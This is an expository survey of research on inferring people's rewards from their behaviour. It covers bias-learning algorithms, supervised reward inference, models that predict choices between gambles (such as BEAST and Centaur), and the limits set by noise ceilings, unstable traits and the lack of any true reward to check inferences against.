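The tests used simulated people on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. Five types of simulated person each had a different bias: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, and overconfidence or underconfidence about where a move would lead. A sixth type planned without bias. Each type had versions with and without Boltzmann noise, making twelve in total.

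Each algorithm received 8,000 policies. The known-reward algorithm had the true rewards for 7,000 of them and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. To score an inferred reward function, Shah and colleagues gave it to a perfect planner and measured how much true reward the planner collected, as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they inferred rewards with networks that had learned only to imitate an optimal planner or a Boltzmann planner, and with an exact planning calculation in place of the network. The scores in the table are averages over groups of simulated people.

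| Method | Five biases without noise | Same five biases with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.4 | 55.1 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.8 | 83.6 | 79.7 |
| Known-reward algorithm | 86.5 | 92.7 | 89.5 |
| Joint algorithm | 86.6 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| Joint algorithm without the near-optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 95.3 | 56.0 | 71.9 |

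The fifth row illustrates the impossibility result. Without the near-optimal start, the joint algorithm inferred rewards that were almost worthless, yet it predicted behaviour better than the other methods. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4 percent of the optimal planner's moves, compared with 62.0 percent for the known-reward algorithm and 63.6 percent for the full joint algorithm. Someone choosing among the three by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing useful about the rewards.

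Learning the behavioural model worked better than assuming one when averaged over all twelve cases, but the advantage came from the noisy cases. In those, the known-reward algorithm did especially well on hyperbolic discounters, scoring about 99 percent, against about 76 percent for the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Without noise, learning the biases was no better on average than assuming optimality.

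Shah and colleagues attribute this disappointing result to the network. When the simulated person was optimal, the exact planner recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, while the two algorithms recovered between 86 and 89 percent. The network's approximations therefore lowered recovery by about ten percentage points. In the noiseless cases, the exact planner also beat both algorithms at inferring the rewards of biased people, although it wrongly assumed that they were optimal. Shah and colleagues conclude that the method will need better differentiable planners to be practical.

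The evidence supports this diagnosis only for people who make no random errors. When people did make random errors, the exact planner did badly because it made too little allowance for them. The fairest comparison would have been with an exact Boltzmann planner, which the published results do not include.

The grids also allowed even a wrong behavioural model to score well. In a podcast interview with Filan, Rohin Shah explained that the score depended mainly on finding the square with the highest reward. If a person eventually reaches that square and stays there, their behaviour reveals it, whatever route they took. Shah had expected knowing some rewards to help much more than it did, and called the version of the problem with known rewards "unrealistic in practice".

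### Learning the reward directly

If the network that imitates planning is the bottleneck, one remedy is to leave it out. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a network to go straight from behaviour to reward. Their method, SRI, needs many tasks for which it has both examples of someone's behaviour and the true reward of a sample of states. One part of the network condenses the behaviour into a list of numbers. Another part takes that list and any state s, and predicts the state's reward. Training minimises the average squared error:

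average of [ R̂(s, B) − R(s) ]²

R̂(s, B) is the predicted reward of state s after seeing behaviour B, and R(s) is the true reward. The labelled states should cover those that a machine using the reward might reach, even if the person never visited them.

This removes the need to specify how people choose. Suppose tea was worth 1 to the person in 90 percent of the training tasks where they reached for it, and −1 in the other 10 percent. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.8, whether the people in the 10 percent were confused, polite or joking.

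Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, as the number of training tasks grows, the predicted reward approaches the average of the possible true rewards consistent with the behaviour, weighted by their probabilities. A machine that maximises this prediction then earns as much on average as any machine could with the same evidence. This is because the total reward from a course of action is a weighted sum of the rewards along the way, so the plan that is best for the average reward is also best on average across the possible rewards.

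The theorem has several conditions:

- Behaviour and rewards in training come from the same distribution as in use.
- The labelled states cover every state that can occur.
- The reward function is continuous, total rewards are bounded, and the sets of states and actions are compact, which roughly means that they are bounded and include their own edges.
- The available networks include one that gives the correct average reward, and there is a common limit on how sharply their predictions can change.
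- Training finds the network with the smallest error on the data.

Researchers cannot usually check the last condition for a large neural network. The theorem also describes what happens with unlimited data and gives no bound on the error with a finite amount. Even a network that learns as much as any machine could may not learn much. If tea lovers and coffee lovers behave identically, for example, the network will predict the average of their rewards.

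### Results on grids and with a robot arm

On Shah and colleagues' grids, SRI came close to the maximum score for every kind of simulated person. Using 5,000 labelled policies for training and 2,000 for checking progress, it matched or beat the known-reward algorithm in all twelve cases. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that it did better because it never had to approximate the person's planning and then work backwards through the approximation. This explanation fits Shah and colleagues' diagnosis. The results also show that the 7,000 labelled examples contained much more information about the rewards than the earlier algorithm extracted.

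Other tests used a simulated robot arm. In the pick-and-place task, the arm had to grasp an object and carry it to a goal whose position varied. SRI inferred the reward only from gestures, in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. Schwarzer and colleagues then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and measured how much of the distance to the goal it closed, averaged over the whole attempt. It scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a policy trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or slightly below, which is unsurprising, since copying a gesture does not move the object.

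The gestures supplied only part of this reward function. They only had to convey the goal's position, because the tasks differed in nothing else. The network learned the value of grasping and carrying from the labelled states. A simpler version that used the gestures to predict the goal's position, and then applied a ready-made policy for getting there, scored 0.79. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn what a gesture means, but working out which location someone means is a much narrower problem than working out what they want.

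SRI also inferred nearly perfect rewards in some tests where the arm reached for the mirror image of the goal. It had learned from labelled examples that people in this group reach the wrong way, and a consistent error like this loses no information. Results were worse when the behaviour contained many random movements, which do lose information.

The method needs many labels. Most experiments used 12.8 million, from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. In a hard version of the tests, the arm circled the mirror image of the goal. Reducing the data in this version to 80 tasks with 100 labels each lowered the score for reaching the goal from 0.93 to 0.50, and the pick-and-place score from 0.78 to 0.02. With 80 tasks and 1,000 labels each, the reaching score was 0.79, so people might be able to label enough data by hand for simple tasks.

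When the labels missed part of the space, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks there, and the new policy led toward them instead of the goal. Pick-and-place was especially prone to this because its reward jumps when the object arrives, whereas the theorem assumes a continuous reward. It was hard to fit the network to both the jump and the small rewards for grasping.

### Where could the labels come from?

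In all of these experiments, a simulator supplied the true rewards. With real people, researchers usually get data with known rewards by setting the goal themselves, as Reddy and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues did. Neural networks that predict laboratory choices learn from gambles whose payoffs the experimenters chose. Sometimes it is enough to know part of the reward. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a driving study that estimated people's skill by assuming little more than that they don't want to hit obstacles.

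Setting a goal does not ensure that people adopt it. A player told to maximise points may also want to finish quickly, show off or try out the controls. If the training data labels points as the player's only goal, the program will learn to treat these other wants as biases, and will then "correct" for them when it infers the goals of someone playing for fun.

Filan described making the known reward more precise by paying people in lottery tickets. $200 may be worth less than twice as much to someone as $100, but two tickets in the same lottery give twice the chance of winning, which expected utility theory counts as exactly twice as good. People may not value the tickets that way. By Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, doubling a chance of winning from 10 to 20 percent raises the weight it gets in a decision only from about 19 to 26 percent. An experimenter who labels two tickets as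 twice as valuable as one has decided in advance that this response is a mistake and not a preference. That may well be right, but it is a normative assumption that the data cannot confirm.

Most of what people want is not points or tickets. To infer these other wants from known-reward data, researchers would have to learn people's biases where the rewards are known and assume that the same biases apply elsewhere. This assumption easily fails when the training setting differs from the one where the model is used. Someone who plans carefully for a cash prize may plan carelessly for retirement. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations of optimistic people, even β did not carry over from one reward function to another.

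Schwarzer and colleagues suggest estimating the labels from people's annotations, stated preferences or facial expressions, and describe this as an important open problem. These signals are also behaviour, so using them would raise the original difficulty again. A frown or a rating depends on how the person expresses what they want, as well as on what they want. More data would reduce only some of the errors. If raters' labels are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the errors cancel out in a network trained to minimise squared error. If all raters undervalue their future health by 30 percent, the network will learn the same bias, however many labels it has.

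*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no source of data could escape this, because records of what people choose, rank or correct are facts about what *is*, and no set of facts entails what *ought* to be. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe their theorem as an instance of this gap between "is" and "ought", which the philosopher David Hume identified. One reply is that researchers can assume a normative framework and use data to fill in the details, as both of Shah and colleagues' algorithms do. *The Specification Trap* objects that even representing human values as a utility function is a moral commitment, and a false one.

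That objection would apply to any method that infers a reward function, whatever behavioural model it uses. The need for some assumption is harder to dispute, but the assumption can be modest. Nearly everyone would accept that people usually try to get what they want, and assuming this was enough to raise the joint algorithm's score from about 3 percent to 86 percent. People are less likely to agree on particular labels, such as whether a smoker's next cigarette has a positive or a negative reward. Even the smoker's own answer may depend on whether we ask before or after the cigarette.

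## How well do the best models predict human choices?

Gambles for money are a convenient source of data with known rewards, because the experimenter states every payoff and probability. In a typical test, people choose between two gambles, A and B, and researchers record the proportion who choose A. A model then predicts this proportion for pairs of gambles it has not seen. Researchers score the predictions by mean squared error, and the square root of this gives a typical error in percentage points.

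Competitions in 2015 and 2018 used gambles chosen to bring out all the known ways in which people depart from maximising expected utility. The model to beat was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which psychologists had designed to predict choices as well as explain them. Under BEAST, a person chooses A if:

[BEV_A − BEV_B] + [ST_A − ST_B] + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's average payoff, and e is random error. ST comes from outcomes the person imagines, often in a biased way. They may imagine the worst outcome, treat all outcomes as equally likely, consider only whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, or favour the gamble they are less likely to regret immediately. Suppose A pays 5 for certain, and B has a 90 percent chance of paying 10 and a 10 percent chance of losing 20. B has the higher average payoff, 7 versus 5. But its worst outcome is −20, and its average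 is −5 if both outcomes are weighted equally, so a person who imagines outcomes in these ways may choose A.

### Starting a network from a theory

Neural networks did badly in this setting at first because they had too few training examples. The 2015 competition offered only 90 pairs of gambles. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, made up for the shortage with simulated data. They generated about 100,000 new pairs, used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each gamble, and trained a network to reproduce these predictions. They then continued training on the human choices in very small steps, to correct BEAST's errors while keeping the rest of what the network had learned from it. They call the result a cognitive model prior because BEAST provides the network's starting point, much as a prior does in Bayesian inference.

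The table gives typical errors in percentage points, calculated from the mean squared errors that Bourgin and colleagues report.

| Model | 2015 competition | 2018 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained only on the human choices | 27 | not reported |
| BEAST (revised for 2018) | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| Competition winner | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| Network trained on BEAST, then on human choices | 7.3 | 6.9 |

The last row makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The winners had to predict choices that the organisers had not yet published, whereas Bourgin and colleagues built their network after publication and tried about 20,000 settings to find a good design. They warn that researchers tend to tune their models to a test set once it is public. The test sets were also small. When the team drew many samples of 210 problems from a larger collection, BEAST's error varied considerably between samples.

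The larger collection, choices13k, contains 242,879 judgements on 13,006 pairs of gambles. With 1 percent of the training problems, or about 100, the network that started from BEAST had a typical error of 13 points, compared with 20 for a network that started from random settings. With all of the roughly 10,400 training problems, both had an error of 9.7 points. Starting from a theory can therefore make up for a lack of data, but it helps less as data accumulate.

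Most choices outside the laboratory do not come with a list of payoffs and probabilities. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) applies the same approach to lotteries described in words. Some of its models were trained first on 20,000 numerical choices labelled by BEAST.

### Learning the theory from the gambles

With thousands of gambles, researchers can also learn parts of the theory itself. Joshua Peterson and colleagues did this in a 2021 paper in *Science*, which Ho and Griffiths (2021) describe in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions*. Each classic theory fixes the form of an equation but leaves some of its functions open. Under expected utility theory, the probability of choosing a gamble is proportional to:

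exp( Σ_i p_i u(x_i) )

Here p_i is the probability of payoff x_i, and u is the utility of money. Prospect theory replaces p_i with a weight π(p_i). Peterson and colleagues used a neural network to fit the curve for u or π to the choices, without fixing its shape in advance. They also trained less restricted networks. One kind assigned a value to each gamble separately, and another took both gambles as input and predicted the choice directly.

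When trained on the full dataset, an unrestricted network predicted choices better than every existing theory. A model that mixed the classic theories matched its accuracy with far less data. The results also suggested that how people value a gamble depends on what they are comparing it with. This would complicate reward inference, because assigning each gamble a fixed value could not account for all of a person's choices.

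Learning u is a small case of reward inference, since u represents how much people want different amounts of money. The estimate of u depends on the equation that contains it. Suppose someone is indifferent between $14.80 for certain and a 10 percent chance of $100, as Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates imply. Under expected utility theory, $100 must be worth ten times as much to this person as $14.80. Under prospect theory, the 10 percent chance has a weight of about 19 percent, so $100 is worth only 5.4 times as much. More data of this kind would make each estimate more precise but would not make the two agree.

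### Using the theory as an input

A learner can also take a theory's predictions as an input. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the model that won the 2018 competition with this approach. The model used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs included the description of the gambles, BEAST's prediction, and 13 quantities based on BEAST's psychological mechanisms. Removing either BEAST's prediction or the 13 quantities made the model less accurate.

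Plonsky and colleagues express a model's accuracy as an equivalent number of observations, which is the number of people whose choices one would have to average to predict the next person's choice as well as the model does. The winning model scored 23.7. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 22.7, which was not significantly worse. Only one of the 20 submitted models used no behavioural theory, and it came sixteenth with a score of 15.2.

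BEAST also did much better than prospect theory, the usual starting point when reward inference allows for attitudes to risk. Plonsky and colleagues compared them on choices people made before receiving any feedback, the situation prospect theory was designed for. BEAST scored 15.2 and the better of two versions of prospect theory scored 7.2, although the researchers had fitted BEAST to a wider range of choices.

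The later published version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky and colleagues, 2025), calls the winning model BEAST-GB. On two large datasets, it predicted choices more accurately than dozens of behavioural models, and more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicted choices well in experimental settings absent from its training data. So theory can still help when data are plentiful, even though starting a network from BEAST made almost no difference on the full choices13k dataset. The results may differ because long training can overwrite a network's starting point, whereas theory supplied as an input remains available throughout.

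### One model for many experiments

BEAST-GB predicts only choices between gambles. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a single model meant to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be written out as text. Its training data, Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on topics such as gambling, memory, learning and planning. Binz and colleagues transcribed each participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw, each choice and any feedback.

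Centaur is based on Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Its developers left these unchanged and trained a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number, to predict the participants' responses. When Centaur predicts a choice, it has access to everything the same person did earlier in the session.

The table shows the typical probability that each model gave to the response people actually made, calculated from the average losses in the paper.

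| Test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar planning task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A choice among three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning questions | 19% | 15% | none available |

In familiar experiments, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one case. But the comparison favoured Centaur in one respect, because it could learn a person's habits from their earlier choices. Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model a single set of parameters for all participants, so it could not tailor those parameters to an individual.

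The new tasks also differ in how far they depart from the training data. The planning task replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the same structure. Psych-101 had no experiments with exactly three slot machines, but it had some with two and some with more than three. Logical reasoning was a bigger departure because Binz and colleagues had left it out of the training data entirely. Centaur improved on Llama there too, but it gave people's actual responses a typical probability of only 19 percent.

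*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that Centaur's training transfers to software engineering. The paper tested Centaur on nine earlier studies in which people had to read and understand computer code. Centaur's predictions matched people's responses more closely than Llama's did.

### How much does size matter?

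Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen models of between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. A model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new participants' choices as well as their reproduction of Centaur did, provided that they trained a larger set of added parameters. In familiar experiments, whether a model had been trained on human choices mattered about ten times as much as its size.

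Model size mattered much more in new experiments than in familiar ones. Oh and Gobet compared eight models with similar designs, which gave people's choices typical probabilities of 58 to 60 percent in familiar experiments. In 18 new experiments, the range was 36 to 45 percent, and the largest models did best. Only three of the fourteen models trained on Psych-101 beat the best language model without that training. Learning from 160 experiments therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions in a new one. This is a serious limitation for reward inference, where the person is rarely taking part in a familiar experiment.

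### What the critics dispute

Some critics suspect that models like Centaur exploit patterns in the sequence of choices and ignore the task. For example, a model could predict many responses just by assuming that people repeat their choices. According to Oh and Gobet, earlier studies of a few experiments found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when researchers removed the instructions or left only the history of choices.

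Oh and Gobet repeated these tests on their own models across 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's improvement over chance remained after they removed part of the text. Without the instructions, 84 percent remained. When they replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than chance. The models' predictions therefore depend heavily on the content of the task. But the test may exaggerate this dependence, because a model that only lacked information could still guess at chance level. Falling below chance suggests that the altered text also misled the models, which were not trained on text like it.

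Orr, Cranford and colleagues (*Not Even Wrong*, 2025) object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. They argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms and rule out some patterns of behaviour. For instance, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but the method behind Centaur could learn to predict such data as readily as real data. They also note that Binz and colleagues never gave people the text versions of the experiments, so a person who saw flashing shapes under time pressure did a different task from the model, which read a description of them.

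In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models reference material about the structure of the planning task, without training them on people's choices in it. Some of these models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. If models built in different ways can produce the same predictions, accurate prediction is poor evidence that any of them works as a person does.

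Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a step towards a unified theory and say the next step is to translate the model into one. They also tested whether it would predict non-human behaviour. In a game where participants had to predict the moves of either people or an artificial player, Centaur was right 64 percent of the time about people and 35 percent about the artificial player. Human participants were also better at predicting people. This shows that training on human data made Centaur specific to humans in that game, but it does not rebut Orr and colleagues' point that the same method could have learned something else.

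The lack of explicit mechanisms is a practical problem for reward inference, because an observer needs to know how a person's behaviour would change if they wanted something different and everything else about them stayed the same. An observer can change the payoff terms in BEAST. Centaur has no separate component for wants, so an observer can only change its input text and hope that the predictions change as a person's behaviour would.

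### The noise ceiling and completeness

Even a perfect model would make errors, because people differ and do not always repeat their own choices. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any model could reach given this variation. A model's raw error can be misleading unless it is compared with this ceiling.

Drew Fudenberg and colleagues proposed a measure called completeness in *Measuring the completeness of theories* (2019). It compares a model's improvement over a simple baseline with the largest improvement possible:

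completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

Suppose that 80 percent of people choose A in half of the problems, and 20 percent choose A in the other half. We score each prediction of a single choice by its squared error, counting A as 1 and B as 0. A baseline that always predicts 50 percent has an average error of 0.25. A perfect model predicts 80 percent in the first half and 20 percent in the second, and its average error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. A theory that predicts 70 and 30 percent has an average error of 0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.17. The theory's completeness is (0.25 − 0.17) / (0.25 − 0.16), or 89 percent. It cuts the baseline's error by less than a third, but that is most of the reduction any model could achieve.

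The best score a model can reach depends on the information it is given. Suppose people never change their minds, and in each problem 80 percent make one choice and 20 percent make the other. A model given only the gambles can't get its error below 0.16, but one also given each person's earlier choice in the same problem can predict perfectly. Scores for a model like Centaur, which is given a person's history, are therefore not comparable with scores for a model of the average person.

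The ceiling on accuracy is also hard to estimate. In choices13k, an average of 16 people responded to each problem. If 70 percent of people would choose option A and each of the 16 chose once, the observed proportion would typically miss 70 percent by about 11 points, which is slightly more than the best networks' error on these data. Participants chose repeatedly, which reduces this noise, but part of the networks' apparent error is still likely to be sampling error.

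Oh and Gobet suggest using models trained on Psych-101 to estimate the ceiling on how well human choices can be predicted. In familiar experiments, the models' scores were so close together that they seemed to be near a limit, and each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before. However, the limit could come from the training method rather than human variability. Oh and Gobet trust the estimates only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

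### From predicting choices to inferring rewards

Ho and Griffiths point out that a model that predicts behaviour from wants can be part of a model that infers wants from behaviour. To make this inference with Bayes' rule, an observer needs the probability of the observed action under each possible reward function. The models in this section give the probability of a choice when the payoffs are stated, so the observer could use one for reward inference by entering each possible reward as if it were a stated payoff.

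Suppose someone declines a bet with an even chance of winning a weekend away or losing $50. An observer wants to know whether the weekend is worth $60 or $200 to this person, and at first thinks the two equally likely. A model of how people choose between gambles might predict that 80 percent of people would decline an even chance of winning $60 or losing $50, and that 40 percent would decline if the prize were $200. After the refusal, the observer should therefore consider $60 twice as likely as $200. Unlike the Boltzmann formula, a model such as BEAST-GB would account for many known biases in this calculation.

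The calculation assumes that people treat a weekend worth $60 to them the same way as $60 in cash. It also treats the proportion of people who make a choice as the probability that one person will make it. If the person declines five such bets, an observer who treats the refusals as independent will double the odds each time and reach 32 to 1. But if everyone in the training data always gave the same answer to the same bet, the last four refusals add no information, and the odds should stay at 2 to 1. Centaur might handle this better, because it predicts each choice from the ones before it. After four refusals, it could predict a fifth whatever the weekend is worth, so the fifth would hardly change the odds.

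A deeper problem is that the stated payoffs in the training data are dollars or points, not rewards. Suppose 20 percent of people accept the bet with the $60 prize. Some may have misjudged it, some may enjoy gambling, and some may not mind losing $50. An observer who wants to know what someone values must distinguish between these people, but a model can predict the proportion very well without doing so, just as plain imitation can predict what drivers and pedestrians do without separating their wants from their mistakes.

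Another limitation of Psych-101, which Oh and Gobet note, is that it never follows the same person across different experiments. Reward inference from known-reward data requires a person's biases to carry over from one task to another, and Psych-101 can't show whether they do. Bourgin and colleagues and Binz and colleagues tested how well their models predicted choices, not whether the models could help infer what people want.

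Accurate predictors can also help indirectly, by exposing faults in simpler models whose terms an observer can interpret. Binz and colleagues give an example in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them positively. Some experts were more reliable than others. A language model suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the choices much worse than Centaur did. Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not, and found that people sometimes went against the majority to follow a more reliable expert. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average:

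value of a product = σ × (ratings weighted by the expert's rank) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

The weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from the most to the least reliable expert, and σ is between 0 and 1. If only the best expert recommends one product and the next two recommend the other, the best expert's product is worth 1 and the other is worth 2 − 1.25σ. A person with σ above 0.8 therefore tends to follow the best expert. The new model fitted as well as Centaur, and an observer can read its parameters directly.

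Ho and Griffiths describe a similar analysis of more than 10 million answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should hit if a collision is unavoidable. Researchers used a neural network's predictions to find which features of the dilemmas a simpler model had missed. Once a feature is explicit, people can discuss whether a car should take it into account.

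## Why can no model of human choice be entirely accurate?

A behavioural model gives probabilities, so it can be entirely accurate about someone who chooses at random. Suppose a person takes tea on 70 percent of mornings and coffee on the rest, with no pattern. A model that gives tea a 70 percent chance every morning is not misspecified, even though anyone who uses it to guess the day's drink will be wrong 30 percent of the time. These errors are part of the noise ceiling. But if the person always takes tea after a bad night and coffee after a good one, an observer who knows how they slept could predict every drink, and a model that ignores sleep is misspecified for that observer.

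Reward inference requires a model that gives the right probabilities both for the choices a person actually makes and for the choices they would make under every other reward function they might have had. More research and data would remove some of the obstacles to building such a model, but not all of them.

### More psychology than anyone can write down

An observer trying to work out why a shopper bought the more expensive coffee may need to know whether she saw the cheaper one, remembered how it tasted and compared the prices by weight. A complete model would have to include all of this, which is why Skalse and Abate connect it to the main open questions of cognitive science. Nobody has proved that those questions are unanswerable, so the limit is a practical one, but researchers working on reward inference can't wait for the answers.

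The usual substitute is a list of known biases. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such a list depends on what psychologists know at the time, and that leaving out an important bias will lead to wrong inferences. Chan and colleagues, who compiled one of these lists, say that people show a mix of irrationalities, "some yet to be discovered".

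Even the known biases are hard to combine. Seven biases can occur in 120 combinations of two or more, and a formula for each bias alone does not determine what they do together. For example, a person might be both optimistic and short-sighted, with ω = 1 in the optimism formula and a discount factor of 0.5. An even chance of an immediate prize of 2 feels to them like an 88 percent chance. If the prize arrives one step later, it is worth only 1 at the time of choosing. Optimism in this formula grows with the value of the outcome, so the even chance now feels like 73 percent, and the person will pay up to 0.73 for the gamble. An observer who had measured the two biases separately might multiply 88 percent by the discounted prize of 1 and expect them to pay up to 0.88. Seeing that they will pay only 0.73, the observer would conclude that the prize is worth about 1.66 to them before discounting,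 when it is worth 2. Experiments would be needed to find out whether real optimism fades with delay like this, and every pair of biases raises a similar question.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing the list of biases with a principle that generates them. Under *resource rationality*, people make sensible use of limited time and thought, and biases are the side effects. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. The principle can favour one explanation over another when simplicity alone cannot. Finding the worst drink on the menu takes as much thought as finding the best, so a person who always picked the worst would not be saving any effort. But the observer must still know how much time and effort each kind of thinking takes the person, and a wrong estimate distorts the inference just as a missing bias does. Some errors may not save effort at all, since it is hard to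 see what thinking a smoker avoids by relapsing.

### People differ, and their scores move

Even if psychologists supplied the right equations, the observer would still have to set the parameters for a particular person, such as how impatient or cautious they are. This works only if those traits remain stable long enough to measure and use.

Psychologists check stability by testing the same people twice and calculating an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

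ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

An ICC of 1 means that everyone gets the same score both times. By a common standard, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good.

Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale analysis of test–retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, retested 150 people on 37 behavioural tasks and more than 20 questionnaires about self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour for the sake of longer-term goals. The two sessions were 115 days apart on average, according to the 2017 poster on the same study. The questionnaires were reliable, but the tasks mostly were not. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2019), which draws on the same retest, reports an average test–retest reliability (ICC) of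 0.80 for questionnaires and 0.45 for tasks. These figures are for the average of a person's two scores, and correspond to roughly 0.67 and 0.29 for a single session. At 0.29, someone who scores 10 points above the average on a task would be expected to score only about 3 points above it next time.

The figure for tasks is more relevant here because reward inference usually starts from behaviour. Eisenberg and colleagues also found that results from the tasks and questionnaires were almost unrelated, although psychologists use both to measure traits such as impulsivity. The questionnaires modestly predicted outcomes in people's lives, but the tasks mostly did not.

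Some traits are much more stable than others. In *EMOTICOM* (2016), a set of tests of emotion, motivation and social judgement, the measure of how steeply people discount delayed rewards had an ICC of 0.70. The measures of how quickly people learn from wins and losses had ICCs of 0.15 and −0.27, which give no sign of a stable trait. An observer therefore has better grounds for treating impatience as a fixed property of a person than learning speed.

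An ICC can be low because people are alike, rather than because each person changes a lot. Suppose that scores on two tasks vary equally within each person, with a variance of 1. If the variance between people is 9 on the first task and 0.25 on the second, the ICCs are 0.9 and 0.2. Enkavi and colleagues attributed the gap in ICCs between tasks and questionnaires to this kind of difference in variance between people. Where people are alike, a model that gives everyone the average parameter loses little accuracy, so low ICCs are stronger evidence against personalised models than against shared ones.

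The same caution applies to measures of how rational someone is. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) had 148 people repeatedly divide money between themselves and their best friend at changing exchange rates. From these choices they calculated how much money each person's inconsistencies would waste. The ICC was between 0.43 and 0.52 between two rounds in the same format, and about 0.4 between formats, such as a diagram and a slider. A value of β fitted to a person's choices in one format may therefore not suit the same person in another. But most participants were fairly consistent, and Nitsch and colleagues attribute the low ICCs to how little people differed, not to large measurement error.

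A model can also fit well even though its parameters change over time. In *Long-term stability of computational parameters during approach-avoidance conflict*, 324 people, many of them psychiatric patients, did a task with nine options and repeated it a year later. The model's two parameters had intraclass correlations of 0.46 and 0.52 between the sessions. Yet the model's accuracy at the second session was 81 percent, compared with 11 percent for guessing.

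Better measurement can reduce this problem, so it is a practical limit. Eisenberg and colleagues combined many tasks into five broad scores, which were more stable than the separate measures. In *Reply to Friedman and Banich* (2019), Enkavi and colleagues also argue that their comparison with questionnaires does not rule out using tasks to measure individuals. An observer who can give someone 37 tasks will learn much more about their traits than one who watches them make a single everyday choice, such as what to eat for lunch. But few applications of reward inference allow that much testing, and a trait that really changes must be measured again.

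### Situations outside the data

People also change how they choose when the situation changes, even slightly. Eisenberg and colleagues used some tasks in which participants respond to what they see as fast as they can, and others in which they do the same but must hold back when an occasional signal appears. The two kinds of task are practically identical on trials without a signal, yet measures of caution from those trials formed a separate group from measures of caution in the ordinary tasks. Eisenberg and colleagues take this to mean that people adopt a different strategy when they may have to stop. A model of caution fitted to the first kind of task would therefore be wrong about the second.

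Researchers could collect data on the second task too, but they cannot do this for every situation. Just 20 yes-or-no features are enough to distinguish more than a million situations. A model has to rely on assumptions where there is no data, and models with different assumptions can match on the collected data and still predict very different choices elsewhere.

Suppose two observers watch someone choose between sure amounts and even chances of winning up to $100. The first assumes that the utility of x dollars is x^0.88. The second assumes that it is 1 − exp(−0.00363x). Both predict that the person would accept about $45 in place of an even chance of $100. Their predictions for smaller prizes never differ by much more than a dollar, so only very precise data could distinguish them. But the first predicts that the person would want at least $4,549 in place of an even chance of $10,000,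 and the second predicts $191.

No finite set of observations can guarantee what a person will do in a situation unlike all of those observed, so the accuracy of any model of human choice is limited in principle. Any one gap in the data is only a practical limit, since somebody could run the missing experiment.

### No true reward to check against

A model can predict a real person's choices correctly in every test and still lead to wrong conclusions about what the person wants, because nobody can look up the person's true reward function. Chan and colleagues considered asking people for pairs of behaviours and reward functions, then testing whether a program could infer the reward functions from the behaviours. They used simulated people instead, because experimenters would need some way of knowing real people's reward functions, and would have to assume how people's biases affect both their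 behaviour and what they report. The experiment would not reveal whether that assumption was wrong.

Comparing what people say with what they do is of limited help in checking a model of their choices. Suppose a gym member says that fitness is worth 30 to them, while a model based on their visits estimates 19. The member may be exaggerating, or the model may not account for their impatience, and the comparison doesn't show which. Even if the two values agreed, both could be wrong, because someone who overrates exercise every January may both praise it and go often.

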